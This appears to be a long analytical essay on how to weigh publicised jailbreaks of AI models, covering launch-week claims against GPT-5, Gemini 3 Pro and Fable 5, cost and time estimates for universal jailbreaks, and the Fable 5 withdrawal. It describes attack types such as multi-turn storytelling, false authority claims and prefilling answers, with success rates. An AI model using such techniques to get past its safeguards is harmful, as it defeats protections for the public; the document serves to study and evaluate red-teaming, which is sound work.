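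A failure too rare to appear in a test may still occur regularly among millions of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating how likely each query in a smaller test is to draw out the harmful behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and using the pattern among the highest probabilities to forecast what will happen with far more queries. A clean test can therefore still be informative if some queries came close to causing a failure. The forecast assumes that future queries will resemble past ones, which is reasonable for ordinary use but much less so for attackers looking for something new.

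*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) evaluates safeguards by how much they slow attackers down instead of by success rates. The developer first estimates how much harm the model would cause without safeguards, based on how long each harmful project would take and how many novices would be willing to spend that long on it. Red teamers then measure how much time the safeguards add. If a project that took two weeks now takes three months, fewer people will attempt it. The developer recalculates the harm and compares it with the risk that already exists without the model. Red teaming can provide an estimate of the added time, but the developer needs another source for the number of people who would still be willing to spend three months.

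## What do the publicised launch-week jailbreaks show?

Most launch-week jailbreaks that reach the news are single successes, published without a count of failed attempts. If genuine, each shows that a safeguard can fail. Headlines usually go further, implying that a model is unfit for business or that it gave someone a working recipe for a weapon. The five best-known claims of 2025 and 2026 concern four models, and the evidence is much stronger for some claims than for others.

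### GPT-5: two firms in one day

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and by the next day two security companies had published attacks on it. *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) reports that NeuralTrust's attack was a single conversation, in which the company used a story to lead gpt-5-chat, one version of the model, gradually into describing how to make a Molotov cocktail. NeuralTrust had no inside access to the model, according to Techzine's *GPT-5 jailbroken within 24 hours*.

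Jordà published a short, redacted excerpt and a results table with one row, which reads "Successful instance observed". The post doesn't give the number of attempts. It calls the results qualitative and says the team chose a single request to test whether the attack was feasible. As a proof of concept, the result is enough to show that the model's refusals could fail over several turns. It can't support the post's claim that the story made the model more likely to comply, because that would require a comparison with conversations without the story.

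Readers would need the redacted part to judge the answer, so nobody outside NeuralTrust can tell whether the description was correct. Even a perfect description would have added little, since a Molotov cocktail is simple and widely described.

Later reports made the claim sound bigger. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* quotes NeuralTrust as saying it ran "controlled trials", although Jordà's post describes one request and no control. OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes "harmful content, including" the Molotov instructions, as if there had been other content. Anyone who used an entry like this to estimate how often models fail would be counting a single conversation.

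The second company, SPLX, ran a much larger test. Its *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) covers more than 1,000 attack scenarios on each of three set-ups: GPT-5 with no system prompt, with a basic one, and with one that SPLX wrote to resist attacks. SPLX ran the same tests on the older GPT-4o. Higher scores are better.

| Model | System prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
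| GPT-5 | None | 11 | 2.3 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | None | 29 | 82.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 57 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 81 | 52.4 | 94.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5 | SPLX's own | 55 | 55.4 | 51.6 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | SPLX's own | 97 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 98.8 |

The headline phrase "nearly unusable" refers to the first row, where GPT-5 ran without a system prompt. A company building on the API can run the model this way, but ChatGPT users never do. The business alignment score in that row means very little. It measures whether a model refuses tasks outside its assigned job and avoids promoting competitors, and a model without a system prompt has no assigned job. GPT-4o scored zero in the same set-up.

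A basic prompt raised GPT-5's overall score from 11 to 57. SPLX describes this prompt in one place as a generic safety instruction and in another as OpenAI's own. The result would indicate how OpenAI's product performs only if the second description is correct. SPLX's own prompt then lowered the overall score to 55 and the safety score by more than five points. SPLX, which sells this kind of prompt, still concludes that its prompt brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels".

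Other results are hard to interpret because the post doesn't explain the scoring. GPT-4o's security score fell by almost 30 points when SPLX added a prompt meant to make the model safer. GPT-5's overall score fell under SPLX's prompt even though two of its four category scores rose by much more than a third fell. The fourth, for hallucination and trustworthiness, stayed at 100. The most useful finding is therefore that GPT-4o had the higher overall score under all three prompts, which is some evidence that GPT-5 was weaker against this mix of attacks.

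SPLX also published a sample exchange about building a bomb. SecurityWeek quotes the start of GPT-5's answer, a cheerful promise to explain, but the quotation stops before any instructions. It shows that the safeguard failed to make GPT-5 refuse, but not whether the answer was useful.

Microsoft's red team had reached the opposite verdict, that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. According to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), SPLX's technology chief, Ante Gojsalic, guessed that the verdicts differed because OpenAI and Microsoft had "probably" run narrow tests that matter little to industry. The verdicts may be compatible, because Microsoft's verdict covered harms such as malware and fraud, while SPLX's overall score also reflects hallucinations and loyalty to the customer's brand.

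Asked about SPLX's results, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had tested GPT-5 on StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak benchmark, and was continually improving its safeguards. OpenAI's system card also cited more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. Neither statement addresses SPLX's figures. CyberScoop's article on GPT-5's weaknesses also describes an attack study by researchers at RSAC Labs and George Mason University, but they tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, not GPT-5.

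### Gemini 3 Pro: five minutes

The requests in the Gemini 3 Pro case were far more serious. Aim Intelligence, a Seoul start-up that red-teams AI systems, said it had obtained instructions for making the smallpox virus and had then used the model's coding tools to build a website explaining how to make sarin gas and explosives. Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025) attributes the story to Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper, which reported that the team got past Google's protections in five minutes.

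There is much less public evidence for Aim's jailbreak than for NeuralTrust's. Gizbot's *Gemini 3 Pro Raises Safety Questions* notes that Aim did not release its prompts, conversations, or full results, and concludes that outsiders can't judge how severe the problem was. The reports don't specify whether the team used the app or the API, how many requests it made, or which safeguards were active.

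Aim called the smallpox steps "viable", but the reports mention no virologist who checked this. In tests by Wu and colleagues, automated judges often accepted false answers, so a detailed and confident reply is poor evidence of a correct one. Aim also said that the model tries to avoid detection, but published no example.

The most widely shared detail was a satirical slide deck that Gemini made, at the team's request, about its own security failure. Such a deck is harmless, and a model could write one even if no safeguard had failed.

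Android Authority asked Google for comment but had received no reply when it published its article. The only public evidence for the claim is Aim's own account. If that account is accurate, this is the most serious of the launch-period claims, because smallpox and sarin are among the subjects that developers guard most heavily.

### Fable 5 and Grok 4.5: the same tester twice

Within 48 hours of Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken the model, which Anthropic disputes. Pliny described a method involving several AI agents and said it had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic has not confirmed that the system prompt posted with Pliny's screenshots is genuine, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026).

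Anthropic disputed the definition of a jailbreak and the origin of some outputs. It also told SecurityWeek that the answers Fable 5 did write contained only general, publicly available information, and that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone bypassing the safeguards to get truly dangerous content.

The switch to Opus 4.8 after a blocked request could explain the outputs that weren't Fable 5's, although Anthropic didn't say whether that happened here. If Pliny used the API, publishing the raw replies, which include the model's name, would help show which model produced the outputs. The usage review is weaker evidence, because Anthropic could find only bypasses its own monitoring recognised. In its reported reply, Anthropic also didn't specify which screenshots it attributes to which model, so outsiders can't check.

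The two sides agree that Pliny got past some of Fable 5's refusals, but disagree about whether the answers would have helped anyone do serious harm. The most important allegation is that Fable 5 explained how to exploit low-level software flaws. If Fable 5 did write that explanation and it works, the cybersecurity classifier failed at its main task, but a screenshot can't establish either point.

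Some accounts left out the dispute. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) presents the bypass of the model's protection against cyberattacks as a fact. VPNCentral reports Anthropic's denial but treats the government's order to suspend the model as the next stage of the same controversy, although the report that prompted the order came from Amazon's researchers.

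In July 2026, Pliny also claimed to have broken xAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI provides better evidence about that model, having found dozens of universal jailbreaks using known static techniques. An experienced jailbreaker could probably have broken such a model quickly, so Pliny's claim is easy to believe. But FAR.AI's result doesn't confirm that Pliny's particular method worked, or how good any answer it produced was.

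### What the evidence supports

| Claim | How soon | Main public evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust on GPT-5 | Within a day of release | Redacted excerpt of one conversation about a Molotov cocktail | A gradual, multi-turn attack got past the model's refusals at least once |
| SPLX on GPT-5 | Within a day of release | Scores from over 1,000 attack scenarios per set-up, with one sample exchange | GPT-5 did worse overall than GPT-4o on this company's test, and much worse without a system prompt than with one |
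| Aim Intelligence on Gemini 3 Pro | Within weeks of release, after "five minutes" of attack | The company's account, as reported in the press | A red-teaming company says it obtained detailed text on smallpox, sarin and explosives |
| Pliny on Fable 5 | Within 48 hours of release | Screenshots and an unconfirmed system prompt | Fable 5 gave some general information after Pliny coaxed it past its refusals |
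| Pliny on Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | FAR.AI's separate tests | Known techniques could break the model, whether or not Pliny's did |

Most of these cases show, at most, that a model produced harmful-looking text. None shows that the text was correct or hard to find elsewhere, and the coverage of the first four doesn't mention anyone independently reproducing the result. Only SPLX ran enough attacks to calculate a success rate, but it published composite scores instead.

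A BBC investigation reported in December 2026 shows how much more work it takes to confirm that instructions are correct. The BBC used publicly available techniques to get bomb-making guides from versions of Grok and Gemini. Licensed specialists then built a device from the instructions and detonated it at a controlled site, according to *BBC safety probe finds AI chatbots give bomb-making instructions* (2026). Gareth Collett, a former head of bomb disposal in the British army, judged the instructions credible.

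Faisal (2026) reports in *BBC Investigation* that the BBC obtained the guides in April, so the test took about eight months to reach the public. By then, Google had withdrawn the version involved. The demonstration doesn't settle whether a novice could use the guides, since a specialist may notice and fill gaps that would stop a novice. Neither report compares the chatbots' guides with what a search engine would have turned up. Unlike the launch-week testers, however, the BBC established that the text described a working device.

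### Why time to first break misleads

How quickly a new model is jailbroken depends on at least four things besides the strength of its safeguards. Journalists like to report the time because it is a simple number and seems to allow comparisons.

What a launch-week jailbreak shows depends partly on what the tester requested. SecurityWeek calls Molotov instructions "a common test to prove a jailbreak", and testers have good reason to choose them, since a success is easy to recognise and does little damage if it leaks. But developers put their strongest protection on other subjects. Fable 5's separate classifiers don't cover psychological manipulation, one of Pliny's subjects, so a request about it may have faced little more than the model's own refusals. A model could be jailbroken on such a subject within hours and still have strong protection against mass-casualty weapons.

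The speed of a jailbreak also depends on preparation. NeuralTrust's basic technique dates from June 2025, according to CyberScoop, two months before GPT-5 was released. The company had already combined it with another method to break Grok-4 within 48 hours of that model's release. For GPT-5 it replaced the second method, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak*. The 24 hours it took to break GPT-5 were therefore the time needed to adapt a working attack. They can't show that GPT-5 was weaker than Grok-4, because the team could build on its earlier work.

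Testers also measure time from different starting points. NeuralTrust's 24 hours began when OpenAI released the model. Aim's five minutes cover only the attack itself. Google had begun rolling out Gemini 3 Pro in November, as Notebookcheck notes, and the story appeared in English at the start of December, so Aim could have spent days preparing. The ratio between the two figures, nearly 300 to one, is therefore meaningless as a comparison of how easy the models are to break.

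The number of people trying also has a large effect. Suppose a tester working alone would need 1,000 hours on average to break a model, with the same chance of success in every hour. If 100 such testers work independently at the same time, the first break will come after 10 hours on average, and with 1,000 testers, after one hour. A famous model can therefore be broken sooner than an obscure one that is easier to break.

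Testers who fail rarely publish anything, so the publicised jailbreaks don't show how often attacks succeed. If 200 people attack a new model on its first day and each has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The public would then see one or two screenshots and nothing from the almost 200 people who failed. It would see much the same screenshots if half of the testers had succeeded and only the two best known had posted their results.

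Selective publication also makes a lack of reported jailbreaks hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 do not seem to have had a comparable publicised jailbreak in their first week. Their safeguards may be better, and both developers report extensive testing. OpenAI ran fixed and multi-turn jailbreak tests on Astra, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent external testing. But jailbreakers may also have kept their successes private, or editors may have lost interest in the story. Some of Gray Swan's attacks on Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in November, so a model can be vulnerable without making headlines.

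A useful measure of how long it takes to jailbreak a model would have to include failed attempts. Each tester would log the hours spent on a fixed set of requests, count preparation separately, and report the total even if nothing worked. Forty hours without a successful jailbreak is informative. Statisticians routinely combine such unfinished searches with completed ones, just as medical trials include patients who are still alive when the study ends.

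### What testers can say in their own defence

Testers have a good reason to withhold some of their evidence. Other people can use a complete transcript of a working attack to repeat it until the developer fixes the flaw, and a complete answer about sarin would be dangerous to publish even after that. Jordà left out the operational details on purpose, and Aim's silence about its smallpox conversation may have been the responsible choice.

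That reason justifies withholding the prompts and answers, but not the number of attempts. A tester can disclose the number of requests and attempts, the exact model, how it was accessed and who judged the answers without helping anyone copy the attack. Kharlapenko and colleagues did much of this for image generators, publishing their success rates but keeping their strategies private. When a company publishes a success without even the number of attempts, readers have to take more on trust than safety requires.

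The need for speed is a better reason to accept small samples, because businesses start building on a new model in its first week. A warning based on one conversation may be worth having before a careful study can appear. NeuralTrust's conversation was enough to show that a filter that checks each message separately can miss a request spread over several.

Publicity may also push developers to act. When the BBC repeated its techniques four months after obtaining the guides, most of the models it tried refused, according to Faisal. Edward Yee of FAR.AI says his team's work has improved the safeguards of most leading models. It is unclear how much outside pressure contributed to the BBC's result, because developers replace their models every few months anyway. The improvement was incomplete, since FAR.AI used similar public techniques in October and again got detailed bomb-making information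 from many models. Even Pliny's disputed claim prompted Anthropic to examine the screenshots and search its recent traffic for real bypasses.

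## How much effort does a break take, and how do developers compare?

The UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every model it has tried, according to Davies. If skilled testers can break every frontier model somewhere, another break adds little information. It matters far more whether a novice could have managed it in an afternoon or whether it took a specialist team. Testers have therefore begun to report how much money, time or expertise a break takes. Testing laboratories rate safes similarly, by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools.

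Most of these figures concern universal jailbreaks, because a single lucky answer takes little effort to get. Effort also needs to be compared across developers. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. A well-defended model therefore protects the public less if an equally capable rival is easy to break.

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched on July 29, 2026, estimates what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak. The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It built the attacks from 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. It generated 1,000 combinations of these techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

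Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team used three rounds. They first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tested it on all 72. They counted an attack as universal in that domain only if it then succeeded on three-quarters of the requests. The first round alone took 60,000 requests per model.

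| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Each of the two low prices is the total spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This implies that the whole search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

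The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates what $58 buys when it describes an attack that worked "across every domain". An attack counted if it was universal in at least one domain. Most of the random attacks were universal in only one, and none was universal for Grok in biology.

An average also doesn't quite measure the effort an attacker would need, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable. The technical report therefore includes a second estimate, which assumes that an attacker screens each attack on eight requests, tests those that pass on about 100, and stops at the first that passes the larger test. This estimate also discounts near-duplicates, so ten variations on one trick don't count as ten separate weaknesses.

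By this estimate, breaking Grok costs $102 to $206, depending on the domain, and breaking Gemini costs $307 to $581. The claim that both models broke for under $300 is therefore true only of the averages. Both methods rank the four models in the same order, but they differ on where Grok is weakest. Cybersecurity is the cheapest domain for breaking Grok in the launch post, at $24, but the most expensive of the four domains where Grok broke in the second estimate.

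The $14,000 figure is a rough estimate that mostly reflects how long the team searched. None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the rule of three, at most about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would be. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 on average, though a lucky one could succeed on the first. The figure is the same for every combination of model and domain where none of the attacks was universal, including Grok on biology.

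The $14,000 estimate is probably also too high for an attacker who screens attacks to save money. Screening cuts the estimated cost of breaking Grok and Gemini by a factor of five to eleven but leaves the $14,000 almost unchanged, even though it should help most against a model on which hardly any attacks pass the screen. Taken at face value, the team's formula seems to put the minimum cost closer to $1,100. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still be clearly harder to break, but the "hundredfold" gap in the headlines could be closer to tenfold.

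### Why biology looked different

No random attack was universal in biology for any of the four models. One reason is that all four companies block many biology requests before the model writes anything. When the team sent requests without a jailbreak, each company's API stopped at least 80% of those about biology. Fable 5's API stopped every request in all five domains, while Gemini's stopped almost none outside biology.

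Errors by the automated judge may be another reason. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the judge had missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the team may have rejected some biology jailbreaks that actually met the bar.

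This problem probably doesn't explain the clean results for Anthropic and OpenAI. The team also checked 200 randomly chosen answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks that the judge had missed.

The leaderboard contains no harmless requests, so it doesn't penalize developers for blocking too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December meant to correct for this. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques, and it gives models credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

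### What "held" meant for GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol "held", although the UK institute had already jailbroken it. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's safety report by the security company Penligent, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the July 9 launch and developed some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks in which the model used tools to find software flaws and write exploits, and they seemed to reduce its ability only slightly.

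FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13, after OpenAI had reproduced the institute's attacks and put countermeasures in place. The institute's team spends much of its time looking for new attacks, while FAR.AI sent fixed combinations of known ones through an ordinary chat interface, without tools. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said this was deliberately not the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

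"Held" therefore meant that none of 1,500 prepared attacks worked on most of the requests in a domain. An attack that worked on 40% of them would not have counted against the model, and neither would a harmful answer to a plain request. GPT-5.6 Sol did give a harmful answer to one of the cyber requests when the team repeated it up to ten times with no jailbreak. Five days after the leaderboard appeared, FAR.AI's own *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cited a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

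The previous model, GPT-5.5, also withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, but the UK institute had needed only six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version was any better.

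FAR.AI's clean leaderboard result also became dated quickly, because it applies to the July version of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company released new versions of Sol and Luna under the same names in August, but kept the July versions in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work.

### Fifteen minutes with an open model

The easiest break in FAR.AI's published work required no search. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (*Security Stress Test*, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The model refused every time they asked in plain words for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. They then tried three attacks.

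| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak already public for the older DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Text inserted at the start of the model's own answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The attack that took ten times as long did no better than the one somebody else had already developed and posted on social media. We learn much about the model only from the easiest attack that works. Struppek and colleagues also report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI later relied on that kind of retained ability when it used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft many of the harmful requests for the leaderboard.

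All three attacks used text. Struppek and colleagues don't say whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro is multimodal, so their result is evidence about open models and not about images or audio.

They ran the attacks through DeepSeek's official API, where the company could still add a classifier or block the known prompt. It can't do either for copies that people have already downloaded, so a 15-minute jailbreak that the developer of a closed model could block overnight keeps working on those copies. Their owners can also retrain them to remove the refusals altogether. Davies says the institute has seen much less progress in protecting models from attackers who can change the weights.

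### Hours of expert work

The UK institute measures effort by how long its own team needs to find a universal jailbreak. Davies calls this a "pretty rough metric", but it has the advantage that the same experienced people attack every model. He gives three comparisons:

| Comparison | Quicker break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes (older) | Over 7 hours (newer) |
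| Latest models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, by type of request | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The same model can therefore be among the strongest or the weakest, depending on the request.

Part of the apparent fortyfold improvement in the first row arises because the team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, but presumably had to find a new one for the newer model. The improvement is still real. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports the same rise from minutes to hours over several generations of models.

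Davies attributes the gains to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to models getting smarter. He reports that in data from a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). This fits FAR.AI's finding that flagship models of the same generation differ enormously. It also means that developers can't expect greater capability alone to fix the problem.

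The institute's newest published times, from 2026, are six hours for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for some of the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks. Both concern cyberattacks, so they don't extend the biology figures, but they provide no evidence that jailbreaks now take days instead of hours. Safeguards may still be improving, because attackers improve too, as Davies stresses, and a much better team could need the same six hours to break a much better defence.

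Hours of human work are also hard to convert into other kinds of effort. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Even at a dollar per hour, that search would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000, yet a few specialists could still find a jailbreak in about an afternoon.

### Testing every new release

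Both FAR.AI's prices and the institute's hours become outdated when a developer releases a new model. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker addresses this by running the same tests on each new release. It combines the company's private test items with successful attacks from its public contests. The tests of chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and include single messages and longer conversations. The score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

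| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 on average to get one harmful answer about chemical weapons from Gemini 4 Neon and about 71 from GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference is real, but an attacker with a script could send that many messages to either model. Getting one answer also takes far less effort than finding a universal jailbreak, which would work across many harmful questions.

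Google's model does worse than OpenAI's, as in FAR.AI's July test, although both companies have since replaced the models FAR.AI used. But biology is now the weaker subject for all three models. This needn't mean that protection in biology has got worse, because the two organisations use different requests and count different things.

The range was wider among the 24 models in Gray Swan's November contest. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

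### Whose cost is it?

All these figures depend on who is attacking. In FAR.AI's test, 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of those the expert built. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. If the expert's attacks cost the same to test as the random ones, the average cost of a universal jailbreak would be about $5 instead of $58 for Grok and about $11 instead of $278 for Gemini. The true figures would be somewhat higher, because successful attacks go through more rounds of testing.

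Those prices exclude the expert's time and the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit. A novice without the toolkit would need more than $58 worth of resources, mostly time. Skill was just as unevenly spread in Gray Swan's contest, where a quarter of contestants broke a model, averaging 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have given up early, so these figures don't measure skill alone.

Once an attacker publishes a working technique, others can use it without having to find it themselves. The DeepSeek jailbreak and the institute's 10-minute break both relied on someone else's earlier work. Measures of effort are therefore most useful for estimating how long a model will last before the first universal jailbreak appears. The harm that follows depends on whether the finder shares the jailbreak and how fast the developer responds.

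The prices also leave out the risk of getting caught. FAR.AI sent tens of thousands of harmful requests to each company. A criminal who did the same from an ordinary account might lose the account or be investigated long before spending $14,000. For closed models, this risk could be a larger obstacle than the money, since a well-funded group could easily afford any of the sums on the leaderboard.

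Some of these testers also work for the companies they compare. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that FAR.AI tests models before release for many frontier developers, and the UK institute and Gray Swan have worked with developers too. This work is partly why they are good at testing, and I would not discount their results because of it. But their comparisons could favour developers that cooperate, because a company that has already fixed its models against a tester's favourite techniques will do better in that tester's comparison than one that hasn't, even if both are equally vulnerable to new techniques.

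In August, F5, which sells security products, also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, using its own tests (*Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not*, 2026). The order of the developers is less stable. In a later version of the ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High is third, behind two Claude models.

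## How serious is a jailbreak, and who decides?

A jailbreak's severity needs to be measured separately from the time it takes to find, because one that takes months may give an attacker nothing more useful than a textbook, while one that takes an afternoon may give expert help with an attack on a power grid. When the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, developers and officials had no agreed measure of severity, and they disagreed sharply about how dangerous the reported jailbreak was.

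### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, after thousands of hours of red teaming, alongside the less restricted Mythos 5. Within three days, US officials knew of a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later acknowledged that the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

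Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12. In the first call, they gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, according to a source close to the company cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

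The Commerce Department had used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from reaching other countries. It had never before used them to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

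On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to resume using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter aimed at one technique. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The approval doesn't show how serious officials thought the original bypass was, because they could have wanted a fix for either a grave flaw or a modest one.

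### The officials' case

The administration's central technical claim was that the bypass removed the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, the more advanced model. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, argued that a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

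Officials were at least as critical of how Anthropic responded. One senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Sacks wrote on June 13 that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. He said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of his account was second-hand.

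The source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The two accounts of the calls may conflict less than they seem to, because officials could easily think a company was refusing if it asked for evidence before acting on an unexplained demand to shut down its main product.

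The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for acting. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, the severity of the response is a poor guide to how serious the government thought the jailbreak was.

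### Anthropic's case and the outside protest

On the evening of the directive, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It called the jailbreak narrow and warned that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

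Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reached a similar verdict after Anthropic showed her Amazon's paper. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote, calling the method "Defense Oriented Prompting" that defenders need (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Her judgement is useful because she read the paper itself, not just Anthropic's summary. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, objected to the consequences, warning that AI companies might keep more models to themselves and become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government.

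Neither side published enough for outsiders to settle the dispute. Officials relied on press briefings and Sacks's post, and released no transcript or test result. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government. Anthropic published a summary of the findings and later named the models it had used for comparison, but it did not release Amazon's report or the records of its own tests. Anthropic's first statement left out the exploit code, which it disclosed on June 30.

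Each party also had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic was losing sales and was already suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute, although Sacks denied any connection with the export controls. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and was also developing competing models. Anthropic's account is still the stronger of the two on the technical question, because it includes specific claims that the government and Amazon were in a position to contradict.

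### Repeating the tasks on weaker models

The most relevant test of severity was whether someone could have obtained the same results without Fable 5. Anthropic checked whether less capable models could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Many could, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Anthropic then repeated the exploit demonstration with other models, and every one it tested produced the same result as Fable 5. The eight models it named include Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model that was several releases old.

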